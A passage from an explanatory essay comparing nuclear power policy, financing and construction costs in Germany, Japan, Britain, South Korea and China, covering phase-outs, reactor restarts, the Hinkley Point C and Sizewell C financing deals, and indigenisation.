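West Germany differed because its anti-nuclear activists had helped found a political party, the Greens, in 1980. Three years later the party entered parliament, where seats are roughly proportional to votes. The Social Democrats (SPD) had supported nuclear power while Helmut Schmidt was chancellor, but in August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl accident, their party conference voted to give it up within ten years. The SPD was in opposition at the time, and the conservative government kept the West German plants open, arguing that the accident was due to an unsafe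 Soviet design.

In 1998 the SPD and the Greens won a majority together. The Greens had 6.7% of the vote, and the SPD needed a partner to govern. The new government agreed on a nuclear phase-out with the utilities in June 2000, and parliament passed it into law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on an average life of 32 years. Owners could move allowances from older plants to newer ones. In return, the government promised not to interfere with the plants while they used up their allowances.

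Germany's nuclear industry was by then too weak to resist strongly. With no orders at home, manufacturers had turned to other work, including wind turbines, and Siemens sold its reactor business to Framatome in 2001. That left the utilities to defend plants they had already paid for. In Japan, about 10,000 companies and 80,000 jobs depended on nuclear power in 2010, and people spoke of a "nuclear village" of utilities, manufacturers, officials and politicians from the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed almost continuously since 1955.

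Cherp and colleagues add that the Greens had a less familiar ally, the coal industry. The SPD was the traditional party of the mining regions, and several ministers were close to coal. When demand is flat, a country can't expand coal, nuclear and wind power at once, so nuclear's decline benefited coal. Between 1997 and 2003 coal received about €35 billion in subsidies. The government exempted coal from a new energy tax on other fossil fuels, and the Greens accepted higher taxes on natural gas, which protected coal from a cheaper competitor. Power companies then planned many new coal plants. Jewell (2017), who co-wrote the study, lists the alliance among the "dubious political compromises" that can help renewable energy.

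The concessions are good evidence that coal benefited from the deal, but weaker evidence that coal caused it. The SPD had represented miners for decades, including the years when it supported reactors. Cherp and colleagues date its support for a phase-out to the 1990s, when competition between the two industries sharpened, but the party had already changed its position in 1986. Chernobyl and the SPD's loss of votes to the Greens explain that timing better. Coal probably mattered more because it made the phase-out politically easy for the SPD, whose own voters had little to lose from it.

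The study also leaves social movements and public opinion out of its framework, arguing that they can't explain the difference because Japan had strong opposition as well. This doesn't show that they had no effect. *Comparative cross-country analysis on preliminary identification of key factors underlying public perception* (Konrad, Espluga and colleagues, 2016) suggests a similar point about the West. It found active opposition in five of the seven countries it compared, including the United States, Spain and the Netherlands, which still run reactors. But the same opposition can have different effects under different institutions. German protesters could win seats with a small share of the vote and then bargain for a law. Japan elects most of its lower house from single-member districts, and no anti-nuclear party there ever held that kind of power.

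Demand does not explain what followed well, because it hardly changed while policy changed repeatedly. In 2010, Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and liberals extended the lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and the other ten by fourteen. The plan, which lasted a few months, would have cut coal-fired output from 274 terawatt-hours to 102 by 2030.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan's north-eastern coast caused a tsunami that flowed over the sea defences at Fukushima Daiichi and flooded its emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled, and some of the area is still uninhabitable.

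Merkel suspended the extension three days later. In the Baden-Württemberg election on 27 March, the conservatives, whose state government had tried to build the Wyhl plant, lost the state after 58 years. They lost it to a coalition led by the Greens, a party that grew out of protests like those at Wyhl. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 for a new phase-out. Eight reactors never reopened, and the other nine received fixed closing dates up to the end of 2022.

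Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima largely returned to the schedule of 2002, as Cherp and colleagues point out, although people often date the phase-out to the accident. All but one of the reactors that closed in 2011 were over thirty years old, and the exception, Krümmel, had barely run since 2007 because of technical faults. Without the accident, the newest plants might have run into the 2030s, but only if the extension had survived the next change of government, and the SPD and the Greens had promised to repeal it.

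Japan lost far more nuclear electricity than Germany did, though it passed no law to close its plants. It had 54 reactors with a capacity of about 47 gigawatts, against Germany's 17 with about 20. Japanese reactors must stop for inspection roughly every thirteen months. After the accident, each one that stopped stayed shut because governors of the host regions would not accept a restart. The governors had no formal veto, but utilities had always sought their consent. The last reactor went offline in May 2012. Two ran again for about a year, and from September 2013 until August 2015 Japan produced no nuclear power.

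A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators. The regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the AEC had both promoted and regulated it in the United States. In 2012 parliament created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which wrote much stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and the loss of power. That September the government, then led by the Democratic Party of Japan, announced that it would aim to end nuclear power in the 2030s.

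Eighteen months after Fukushima, both governments were planning to give up nuclear power. Germany had put its plan into law with the support of every large party. Japan's cabinet never fully adopted its phase-out strategy, and the Liberal Democrats dropped it after returning to office in December 2012. They later set a target of 20–22% of electricity from nuclear power in 2030, less than half the share in the 2010 plan, which had called for fourteen more reactors.

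### Restarts in Japan

The 2030 target is now out of reach or nearly so, because nuclear power's share was still under 10% in 2025. Only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted by June 2026 (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*). Owners have permanently closed 21 others, and the rest are idle.

The most recent restart is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, TEPCO's first since the accident. The regulator approved the design of its safety upgrades in 2017, then barred the plant from operating between 2021 and 2023 over security lapses. The governor of Niigata, where the plant stands, gave consent only in late 2025. The reactor restarted in early 2026, nearly fifteen years after the accident.

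Most of the delay elsewhere comes from backfits and their reviews. Utilities have to add sea walls, filtered vents and a separate back-up control centre that could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack, all to plants designed decades ago. TEPCO announced in November that it would delay its next restart, of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, after finding a construction problem, according to Paraskova's *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (2026). Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) puts the delay at more than a year and attributes it to the anti-terrorism centre. At Tokai 2, near Tokyo, the owner has moved the end of its safety works from December 2026 to February 2029 because builders found gaps in the concrete under a sea wall and had to redesign it, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期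 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026).

The regulator has begun to relax its deadlines. Utilities had five years from the approval of the anti-terrorism centre's construction plan to finish the centre. In August 2026 the regulator said it would count from the start of operation instead, so the Onagawa 2 reactor will avoid a shutdown in December, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants more restarts and new reactors. In July 2026 the government set its first numerical targets for replacement since the accident, up to five reactors by the 2040s and fourteen by the 2050s. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that parliament also passed a law that month allowing public financing for them. Utilities need this financing because they can no longer count on recovering the cost of a reactor. They can now lose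 customers to competitors, since the government opened the electricity market in stages, ending with households in 2016.

A lack of storage for spent fuel could stop the reactors that Japan has already restarted. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is one of three plants whose cooling pools will be full within five years, and the pool at reactor 6 is already 88% full. Japan has planned for decades to reprocess its spent fuel, but the owner of the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has repeatedly postponed its completion. Japan also has no permanent disposal site for the waste.

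### Can Germany go back?

Germany planned to close its last three reactors at the end of 2022, but after Russia cut off most of its gas supply to Germany that year, the government let them run until 15 April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a conservative, now calls the phase-out a "serious strategic mistake" (NEI Magazine, *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*). But in March 2026 he said, "The decision is irreversible. I regret that, but it is like that" (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*, 2026).

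Merz is wrong about the law, since parliament can amend it as it did in 2002, 2010 and 2011. The physical obstacles are greater. Workers are dismantling all the closed plants, and each month of work makes a restart more expensive. Japan kept its idle reactors in place and staffed, which is why Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 could return after so long.

In June 2026 a group of former managers of German nuclear plants urged the government to halt the plants' dismantling. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes their letter and the report behind it, by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia. The report concludes that up to fourteen reactors could run again and that investors would find this attractive without subsidies if politicians clear the way. It assumes that preparations begin in January 2027.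 The managers admit that the plants' owners have no interest in restarting them under current conditions, which is a reason to doubt the report's cost estimate, but say other investors would step in if the law allowed it.

Small reactors would avoid the problem of the dismantled plants, but ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that specialists in the economics ministry apparently consider them not yet ready for the market. The minister, Katherina Reiche, has called the phase-out a "huge mistake" but rules out a return to conventional reactors. Defence24, a Polish news site, reports that the government is turning instead to natural gas and possibly coal.

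## Britain: how ownership and financing shaped what was built

Britain has changed how it finances reactors several times, while its sites and approach to safety have changed far less, so it is a good case for isolating the effect of financing. State utilities built the early stations. Parliament then opened the electricity industry to competition, and no company committed to a new reactor until 2016. Two plants have gone ahead since, under contracts that allocate construction risk differently.

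### Gas-cooled reactors and cheap public money

Calder Hall opened in 1956 and gave Britain an early lead in nuclear power, although its main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. Its design became the model for the Magnox stations, named after the magnesium alloy that encased their fuel. They used natural uranium, a graphite moderator and carbon dioxide coolant. After the Suez crisis of 1956 threatened oil supplies, the government tripled its target for nuclear capacity. Competing groups of engineering firms built nine commercial Magnox stations, each to a different design, and the last opened in 1971. Most ran reliably for decades, but their electricity cost more than coal power.

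In 1965 the government chose to develop this design further instead of buying American light-water plants. The *advanced gas-cooled reactor* (AGR) uses enriched fuel and runs much hotter, which lets its turbines turn more of the heat into electricity. The only one in operation at the time was a 30-megawatt prototype at Windscale, and the commercial reactors had to be about twenty times as large.

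The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state utility for England and Wales, ordered the first advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) station, Dungeness B, from a consortium that had little more than an outline design, and expected power in 1970. The consortium collapsed in 1969, and builders had to redo work on the pressure vessel because the boilers would not fit. Dungeness B first supplied the grid in 1983, and its second reactor entered commercial operation in 1989. Meanwhile, two other consortia were building four stations to two different designs. Hinkley Point B, the quickest of these, took more than eight years to start up. Only the last two AGR stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, repeated an earlier design.

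Like EDF in France, the CEGB had a state owner, cheap loans and customers who could not buy electricity elsewhere. EDF used these advantages to order 34 similar reactors from one supplier, while Britain ordered 14 AGRs in three versions. Cheap public money made both programmes possible but did not make the British one well run. EDF, which now owns the surviving AGRs, has extended the lives of the four at Heysham 1 and Hartlepool by two years, to March 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026).

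### The failed sale of 1989

Margaret Thatcher's government planned to split the CEGB's power stations between two companies and sell both. It put the reactors in the larger one, National Power, hoping that the coal stations would support them financially. The CEGB had long maintained that nuclear power was cheap, but people buying shares wanted to know what the company would owe. Its liabilities included reprocessing the spent Magnox fuel and dismantling the old stations. These liabilities predated the planned sale, but nobody could state their cost with confidence, and it kept rising.

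The sale also made capital more expensive, because private owners wanted a higher return than the state did and wanted their money back sooner. Suppose a state utility and a private company each build the same plant over seven years. The state utility borrows at 5% and recovers the cost over forty years, while the private company needs 10% and recovers it over twenty. By the interest formula given earlier, the private company has to charge 2.4 times as much for the capital. Estimates of the cost of nuclear electricity jumped during the sale partly because the CEGB had understated its costs, as critics of nuclear power said, but much of the jump came from the change of owner, as its supporters said.

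Investors would have wanted the government to guarantee them against the unknown costs, and ministers would not guarantee enough. They withdrew the Magnox stations from the sale in July 1989 and the other reactors that November. They also halted plans for three more pressurised-water plants to follow Sizewell B, which was already under construction. A state company kept the English and Welsh reactors, and a levy of about 10% on electricity bills covered most of the gap between its costs and its income. In 1996 the government sold the AGRs and Sizewell B, as British Energy, for less than Sizewell B alone had cost to build. The state kept the Magnox stations and their clean-up bills.

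### Why nobody built after Sizewell B

Sizewell B opened in 1995. The CEGB had planned a near copy at Hinkley Point, which the government approved in 1990 after a long public inquiry. Although the design also had a safety case, nobody built the second plant.

The market deterred companies from ordering reactors. A company that ordered one would have had to bet on electricity prices thirty or forty years ahead, with no captive customers to pay if it was wrong. A gas station took two or three years to build and cost a fraction as much, and because gas stations usually set the market price, their owners could expect that price to rise and fall with their fuel costs. British Energy's experience was also discouraging. It had bought its reactors at a steep discount but still needed an emergency government loan when wholesale prices fell in 2002. EDF bought the company in 2009.

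From 2008 the government invited private companies to build nuclear plants at eight sites, while promising firm limits on what customers and taxpayers would pay. *Sizewell C* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports that four projects to follow Hinkley Point C were in development in early 2017, and that only Sizewell C was left by the end of 2022. Hitachi wrote off £2 billion on its planned plant at Wylfa in Wales after it and the government failed to agree terms. The safety regulator had already accepted Hitachi's reactor design, and the government had offered to lend money, buy shares and guarantee the price of the electricity.

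### Hinkley Point C: investors carry the risk

Only one deal succeeded under this policy, the contract for difference that EDF and the Chinese company CGN signed in 2016 for two EPRs at Hinkley Point C. France plans a similar contract for its EPR2s.

EDF and its partner pay for construction, and customers pay nothing until the plant runs. The plant then sells its electricity on the market under a 35-year contract with a fixed *strike price*. Customers make up the difference when the market price is lower, and the plant refunds the difference when it is higher. The strike price was £92.50 per megawatt-hour in 2012 prices, but fell to £89.50 (about £129 in 2025 prices) when Sizewell C went ahead. If the market price is £80, customers add £49 through their bills. If it is £150, the plant refunds £21. After 35 years, the plant earns only the market price.

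Because the price is fixed, an overrun comes out of EDF's profit. EDF expected to spend £18 billion and open the first reactor in 2025. EDF's *2025 annual results* (2026) put the cost at £35 billion in 2015 prices, the first reactor's start in 2030, and the added cost of another year's delay at £1 billion. The previous estimate, from January 2024, was £31–34 billion, according to an AFP story carried by BSS (2026). EDF's *2026 half-year results* (2026), published in July, reported that the second reactor vessel was in place and gave no new cost or date. EDF has already written down its investment by £8.8 billion in a single year's accounts.

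British customers have done well out of this so far, but the contract price includes a charge for the protection. The National Audit Office's *Hinkley Point C* (2017) gives a construction cost of £18 billion. The investors expected to earn about 9% a year, or roughly 7% after inflation. If the £18 billion were spent evenly over nine years of construction, recovering it with that return over the 35-year contract would take about £77 per megawatt-hour. Of that, £21 repays the £18 billion and £56 is return on capital. The strike price was worth about £97 at the time, which suggests that more than half of it was return. The calculation is rough because it ignores tax and what the plant will earn after the contract ends.

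### Sizewell C: customers share the risk

EDF ruled out a second deal on those terms. In 2022 Parliament approved a different arrangement, the *regulated asset base*, which British water and electricity networks had long used for assets they already owned. In 2025 the government and private investors agreed to use it to finance Sizewell C, a plant on the Suffolk coast that will be a near copy of Hinkley Point C.

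As the company builds, the money it properly spends is added to an account called the asset base. Since late 2025, customers have paid a return on the balance through their bills. The return is set at 6.73% above inflation during construction. Paying early stops interest from compounding. If a $6 billion plant takes twelve years to build and the interest rate is 7%, interest adds about $3.3 billion by opening day. Customers who pay the interest as it arises pay about $2.4 billion instead. Whether they gain depends on what else they would have done with the money, and a household with credit-card debt probably loses.

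Once the plant runs, the energy regulator, Ofgem, will set its income to cover running costs, tax, a return and the gradual repayment of the asset base. If electricity sales bring in less than this, customers will pay the difference, and if sales bring in more, customers will receive the surplus.

To decide who pays for overruns, the government set a lower threshold of £40.5 billion, near the middle of the company's forecasts, and a higher one of £47.7 billion, which the company thinks it has about a 90% chance of staying under. If the plant costs £44.5 billion, half of the £4 billion excess goes into the asset base, where customers pay for it, and shareholders absorb the rest. Above £47.7 billion, investors can refuse to put in more. The energy secretary would then have to choose between charging customers, spending public money, and cancelling the plant and compensating its owners.

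The state also supplies most of the money. It owns 44.9% of the company and will lend up to £36.6 billion. EDF holds only 12.5%, and the other shareholders are the Canadian pension investor La Caisse, the energy company Centrica and Amber Infrastructure.

The National Audit Office published the company's expected income and payments over the plant's life, so the cost of the return on capital can be calculated. The returns below are what lenders and shareholders receive, minus what they put in. Figures are in 2024–25 prices, and the columns do not add up exactly because of small differences in the treatment of inflation.

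| Use of Sizewell C's lifetime income | Plant costs £40.5 billion | Plant costs £47.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to lenders and shareholders | £63.9 billion (41%) | £76.5 billion (43%) |
| Construction | £41.5 billion (27%) | £49.0 billion (27%) |
| Operation and fuel | £30.8 billion (20%) | £30.8 billion (17%) |
| Tax | £18.4 billion (12%) | £20.4 billion (11%) |
| Fund for dismantling the plant | £2.3 billion (1%) | £2.5 billion (1%) |
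| Total income | £155.7 billion | £179.4 billion |

Returns to lenders and shareholders cost one and a half times as much as the plant itself. The government is both a lender and a shareholder, so it receives a large part of them. The Treasury plans to give its profit back to customers, which would lower the price at the £40.5 billion threshold from £152 to £133 per megawatt-hour, but a future government could keep the money.

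Even at £133, Sizewell C's electricity would cost slightly more than Hinkley Point C's, although the company expects to build the plant for 22% less than Hinkley's lowest current estimate. Hinkley's price was set before its overruns, and government borrowing costs have since risen by about four percentage points. Allowing for that rise, the National Audit Office estimates that sharing the risk and copying an existing design together cut the cost of finance by about five percentage points.

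### Who gains from the Sizewell C deal

Private investors in Sizewell C expect to earn 12–13% a year if the plant costs £40.5 billion and they sell their shares after construction. If it costs £47.7 billion, they would earn 10.8–11.4%. They would receive more cash, £10.7 billion instead of £9.7 billion, but about three and a half years later. *Sizewell C* (2026), by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, calls this "a terrible deal for the UK taxpayer". It calculates that an overrun to £47.7 billion would cost customers £9.8 billion more during construction and £12 billion more afterwards, while private investors would put in an extra £30 million.

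The government replies that private shareholders will manage the project better than the state would. It estimates that they would have to save at least £3.9 billion and two years to justify their cost. That is possible, but the risk of losing less than two percentage points of return gives them little incentive to do it. The stronger argument for the deal is that ministers had no credible alternative plan, and EDF was the only developer left after the other projects collapsed.

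Steve Thomas, an energy policy professor, argues in Policy Brief's *Sizewell C* (2026) that the government should cancel the plant now, after spending £8.7 billion, and that this would save customers £58–98 billion over sixty years. But the government's modelling shows a net benefit of £3.9–18 billion over building more wind farms, because it includes the extra power lines and back-up that wind would need. Offshore wind won contracts at £91 per megawatt-hour in early 2026, so the case for Sizewell C depends on those system costs. The benefit disappears in the government's least favourable case, which assumes that the plant costs £47.7 billion and has a shorter working life, and that wind is cheaper.

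The company estimates that Sizewell C will cost £38.2 billion and that both reactors will be running by July 2039. In August 2026 it replaced the main contractor for two access roads after they failed to agree on the cost, and the roads are late, according to a *Financial Times* story in nuclear-news' *Sizewell C nuclear project suffers setback after road building delayed* (2026).

### The 2025 taskforce

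In 2025 the government also asked the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator, to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and describes regulation as central to the country's nuclear decline. According to the review, each project answers to several regulators, with no one in overall charge. Regulators demand costly measures against small risks because they are punished for accidents but never rewarded for cheap, safe plants. Legal requirements focus on procedure rather than results, government departments are slow to decide, and companies that face little competition have little reason to object.

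The taskforce made 47 recommendations. Under them, a single commission would take the final decision on major nuclear questions, and the government, rather than each regulator, would define how much risk is tolerable. Developers could pay into a nature fund instead of carrying out lengthy studies of each site's wildlife.

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle at its autumn Budget, and Vallance (2026) promised in *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the changes would "strengthen safety by focusing on outcomes". One lead regulator is to take charge of each project immediately, and the other reforms are due by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. The industry's trade body welcomed the recommendations, while the Wildlife Trusts, a group of conservation charities, opposed the change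 to the wildlife rules. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the taskforce's case studies because Fingleton chose not to cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people would speak openly. He also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

### Financing against regulation

Hinkley Point C is the best evidence for Fingleton. EDF reports that it had to make 7,000 changes to the reactor design to get British approval. In 2015 prices the plant will cost about £10,700 per kilowatt, while Flamanville 3 cost roughly £5,900 at the exchange rate of the time. Neither figure includes interest, so financing can't explain the gap. Regulation probably explains some of it, but so might British wages, the site, and an industry that had not built a reactor since Sizewell B. Nobody has separated these effects. Flamanville 3 and the Finnish EPR each cost about four times the original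 estimate without British regulation.

Financing explains much better why Britain built nothing for so long. The planned copy of Sizewell B at Hinkley Point had permission, and Hitachi's design had passed its safety review, but neither was built because no one would take on the risk. Power from Hinkley Point C will cost customers nearly twice as much as EDF has agreed to charge for power from Sizewell B between 2035 and 2055, mainly because the Hinkley price has to repay the construction of a new plant and give its investors a return. The agreed price for Sizewell B is £70.50 per megawatt-hour in 2025 prices, including the cost of an £800 million refurbishment.

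For a new plant, construction and financing costs multiply each other. If better rules and repetition cut Sizewell C's construction cost by 22%, returns and tax would fall roughly in proportion, and customers would save about £27 billion over its life. The Treasury saves them about £19 billion by handing back its profit as an investor, even if construction doesn't improve. But cheap finance has never made a British reactor easier to build, and Dungeness B was difficult to build even under full state ownership. Putting the whole risk on investors hasn't helped either. Investors in Hinkley Point C had every reason to control costs, but costs still doubled.

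## South Korea and China: building in series while costs fell or held steady

South Korea and China began by buying finished plants from foreign vendors, whereas Britain chose in 1965 to develop its own reactor instead of buying an American one. The two countries then required the vendors of later plants to teach local firms how to build them. They repeated a few designs, each time replacing more of the imported components and engineering with domestic ones, a process called *indigenisation*. State-owned utilities ordered the plants with cheap credit and at a fairly steady pace, so a manufacturer that learned to forge reactor vessels could expect repeat orders.

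Starting late helped South Korea. When it settled on a standard design in the late 1980s, American utilities had been running pressurised-water reactors for more than twenty-five years and had already discovered many of the reactors' faults at their own expense.

### The Korean standard plant

Westinghouse built South Korea's first power reactor, Kori 1, under a turnkey contract, and it opened in 1978. Korean firms supplied only about 8% of it. Over the next decade the state utility, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), bought more reactors from American, French and Canadian vendors. KEPCO took over managing each project, while Korean companies did more of the construction and made more of the parts.

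The important contract, signed in 1987, was for two reactors at Yonggwang (now called Hanbit). For the first time, Korean companies were the main contractors and foreign firms worked under them. The American vendor Combustion Engineering won the reactor contract partly because it agreed to hand over its design documents and computer codes and to train Korean engineers. No American utility had ordered a reactor for nine years, so the company had little home business to protect from a future competitor.

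Korean engineers used that design to develop the Korean Standard Nuclear Plant, a 1,000-megawatt pressurised-water reactor later renamed the OPR-1000. Twelve reactors of this family, including the two at Hanbit, opened between 1995 and 2015, most after about five years of construction. The APR1400, a larger version with more safety equipment, followed in 2016.

The Breakthrough Institute's seven-country study found that South Korea's overnight cost per kilowatt fell by about half between its first reactor and those it began in 2008. Critics dispute how the study compared countries. A more basic weakness is that the Korean figures came from the utility and no outside auditor has checked them. This matters because the state audit in France cut the accepted estimate of French cost escalation by more than half. Shangwei Liu, a Harvard researcher who compiled China's construction costs, said in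 a talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, that South Korea's experience probably resembled China's, but that someone who does not read Korean could not validate the Korean data.

Construction times are easier to check, and they have grown much longer. Shin-Kori 3, the first APR1400, took eight years, and Shin-Hanul 1 took more than ten. A new and larger design slowed the builders, as one had in France, and so did faulty cables, safety reviews after earthquakes, and politics.

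### Barakah

In December 2009 a KEPCO-led consortium won a contract to build four APR1400s at Barakah, the first nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, beating a French group that offered the EPR. The price was about $20 billion, or $3,600 per kilowatt. Shin-Kori 3, the plant meant to prove the design, was then only a year into construction.

Barakah's first reactor was due in 2017 and began commercial operation in April 2021. The fourth followed in September 2024. Each took eight to nine years from the start of construction. Some of the delay came after the building work, because the first reactor was structurally complete in 2018 but its operators were not ready to run it. Barakah is still the best evidence that Korean firms can build cheaply outside Korea. No Western company has built a plant for close to that price this century.

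Barakah's contract price probably understates its cost. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, began arbitration against its parent company, KEPCO, in 2025 over about $1 billion of extra work on the project. Abu Dhabi's government also helped by lending most of the funds at low interest.

Nearly forty years after the technology transfer, South Korea could build the APR1400 without its original American supplier but still could not export it freely. Westinghouse, which had absorbed Combustion Engineering's reactor business, argued that the design still contained its technology and that KEPCO needed its permission to export it. They settled in January 2025. According to Korean press reports, the Korean side agreed to pay $175 million in licence fees and buy $650 million of goods and services for every reactor it exports.

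### Forged certificates

In November 2012 South Korea's government shut two reactors at Hanbit after learning that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of small parts, such as fuses and cooling fans. A more serious forgery came to light in May 2013. Cables that carry control signals to emergency equipment at four newer reactors had failed tests that simulated an accident, and a testing company had altered the reports to show that they passed. The regulator stopped two running reactors and kept two others from starting, and the utility had to replace the cables. The builders of Shin-Kori 3 and 4 also had to strip out cable they had already installed.

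By October 2013 prosecutors had indicted about a hundred people, including a vice-president of KEPCO and a former head of the company that runs the reactors. Many people at the utility, the design firm, the testing companies and the suppliers knew one another, often from earlier jobs, and few had a reason to report a problem.

Korean suppliers forged the same kind of quality paperwork that critics of American practice say adds a lot to the cost of parts and little to their safety. An honest report on the cables would have exposed a real defect. Some of South Korea's cost advantage may therefore have come from inadequate checks. No one has estimated how much, and it is unlikely to explain a halving of costs. Building in series made the fault harder to contain, because several reactors of the same design had the same cable.

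### Three changes of policy in nine years

Public trust fell after the scandal and the Fukushima accident. Moon Jae-in, elected president in 2017, promised to build no new reactors and to close old ones when their licences expired. His government halted construction of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish them. After a month of study and debate, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, although a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Construction resumed, but the government cancelled Shin-Hanul 3 and 4, for which factories had begun making parts, and the state closed Wolsong 1 before its licence expired. State auditors later found that the official assessment had unreasonably understated the value of keeping Wolsong 1 open.

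Yoon Suk-yeol, elected in 2022, reversed the policy, and the regulator licensed Shin-Hanul 3 and 4 in September 2024. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, said in September 2025 that new reactors were unrealistic because they would take fifteen years and had no site. But in January 2026 Lee approved two more, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026).

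The pause did less damage to South Korea's nuclear industry than similar pauses did in France or the United States. Apart from the halt at Shin-Kori 5 and 6 in 2017, builders kept working on reactors ordered before Moon took office, so the workforce never dispersed. Doosan, which makes the reactor vessels, needed emergency loans from state banks in 2020, though it was also losing coal orders. An industry can survive five years without new orders if the old orders last that long, but South Korea's experience does not show what a longer gap would do.

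### How China replaced imported parts

China followed the Korean method on a larger scale and with more suppliers. In a 2025 comment article in *Nature*, *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues divide the process into three stages.

From the 1990s to 2005, China imported reactors to get electricity quickly. French firms supplied the first large plant, Daya Bay near Hong Kong, and Canadian and Russian vendors also sold reactors. Chinese firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler conventional components, while engineers began developing a Chinese design based on the French one.

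Between 2005 and 2010, Chinese manufacturers moved on to complex safety-critical parts, including reactor cores. China built about thirty reactors to two home-grown designs, the CNP and the CPR.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, China turned to reactors with more advanced safety features, working with American and French partners and developing its own model, the Hualong One. Part of this shift began before the accident, since China started building its first AP1000s, at Sanmen, and its first EPRs, at Taishan, in 2009.

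Foreign vendors had reason to cooperate, since China was the largest market and they had few others. Westinghouse's contract for the AP1000 allowed China to own any version larger than 1,350 megawatts, and engineers at a Chinese state company enlarged the design into the Guohe One, also called the CAP1400. *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, reports a similar shift at Russian-designed plants in China, where Rosatom's role has shrunk to technical assistance. It also reports that, according to Russian experts, Chinese crews now build Russian designs faster than Rosatom does.

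### What happened to Chinese costs

Liu and colleagues collected construction costs for China's plants from public sources, mainly the environmental assessments that developers must file, which usually give the total investment. They also drew on news stories, industry reports, statistical yearbooks and interviews. They used final costs where they could find them, such as 85 billion yuan for Taishan instead of the original budget of 50 billion.

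A plant's total investment includes interest, so the researchers removed it using each plant's construction time and a 3.5% rate, typical of what China's state-owned nuclear companies pay. They converted the results to 2020 prices and to dollars. Most Chinese reactors open in pairs, and the researchers gave both the same cost.

Liu and colleagues found that China's overnight cost per kilowatt had halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since. By their count, costs over the four decades to the 2000s rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. Their published chart understated French costs because it showed Flamanville 3 at $4 per watt, the bottom of the range of estimates, and omitted the "more than" symbol. They later published a correction noting that French auditors put the figure above $10.

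The researchers mainly credit indigenisation. They plotted each plant's overnight cost against its domestic content rate, the share of contract value that went to Chinese firms, and fitted a straight line. Plants with more domestic content tended to be cheaper. They also report that some Chinese-made parts, such as tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones.

A simple model shows how much work this explanation has to do. Suppose everything that goes into a plant, including labour, costs half as much from a Chinese supplier as from a foreign one, and let *s* be the domestic share of the contract value. Each yuan spent at home then buys twice as much as a yuan spent abroad, so

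cost = cost of an all-imported plant ÷ (1 + s)

| Domestic content by value | Cost compared with an all-imported plant |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% |

The savings shrink as *s* rises, from a third of the cost for the first 50 points to only 7% for the last 25. This fits the observation in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (Liu, 2025) that costs in both China and South Korea seem to stabilise once domestic content passes 75%. But in the model a plant's cost halves only if nearly everything in it costs half as much, and the evidence for half-price supply covers only some of the equipment. For indigenisation to account for the whole fall, Chinese engineering and site labour must also have been much cheaper than foreign labour.

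### Did repetition make the reactors cheaper?

If experience makes reactors cheaper to build, the effect should appear in a country that builds dozens in a row, as China has. Liu looked for it in several ways and found little evidence. Later CNP reactors were not significantly cheaper than earlier ones. CPR reactors did get cheaper, but their domestic content was rising at the same time and builders were moving from two reactors per site to four and six, so the effect of experience can't be separated from those changes.

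Construction time is a better test because the dates are public and accurate. In Liu's regressions, firms that put up buildings got faster with experience, while firms that installed equipment got slower, probably because the equipment differed between designs and became more complicated. The second reactor in a pair took no less time than the first.

Liu concludes that savings come mostly from the first several units, and doubts engineering studies that predict large, continuing reductions over ten or fifteen. This finding supports building in series less strongly than people often assume when they cite China, and it agrees with the French evidence on repeated designs. Costs in China are rising with the move to newer designs. The data can't rule out modest learning within pairs, because the researchers assumed that both reactors in a pair cost the same.

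China built reactors quickly from the start, and its construction times stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues report that construction typically takes five to six years, about half as long as in France or the United States. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026) gives an average of six years for 2012–2021, against about nine worldwide. The first AP1000s and EPRs took nine years or more. Stable construction times may have been worth more than falling ones, because they show that China mostly avoided the mid-construction changes that had been so costly in the United States.

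### Exchange rates, wages and the state's own figures

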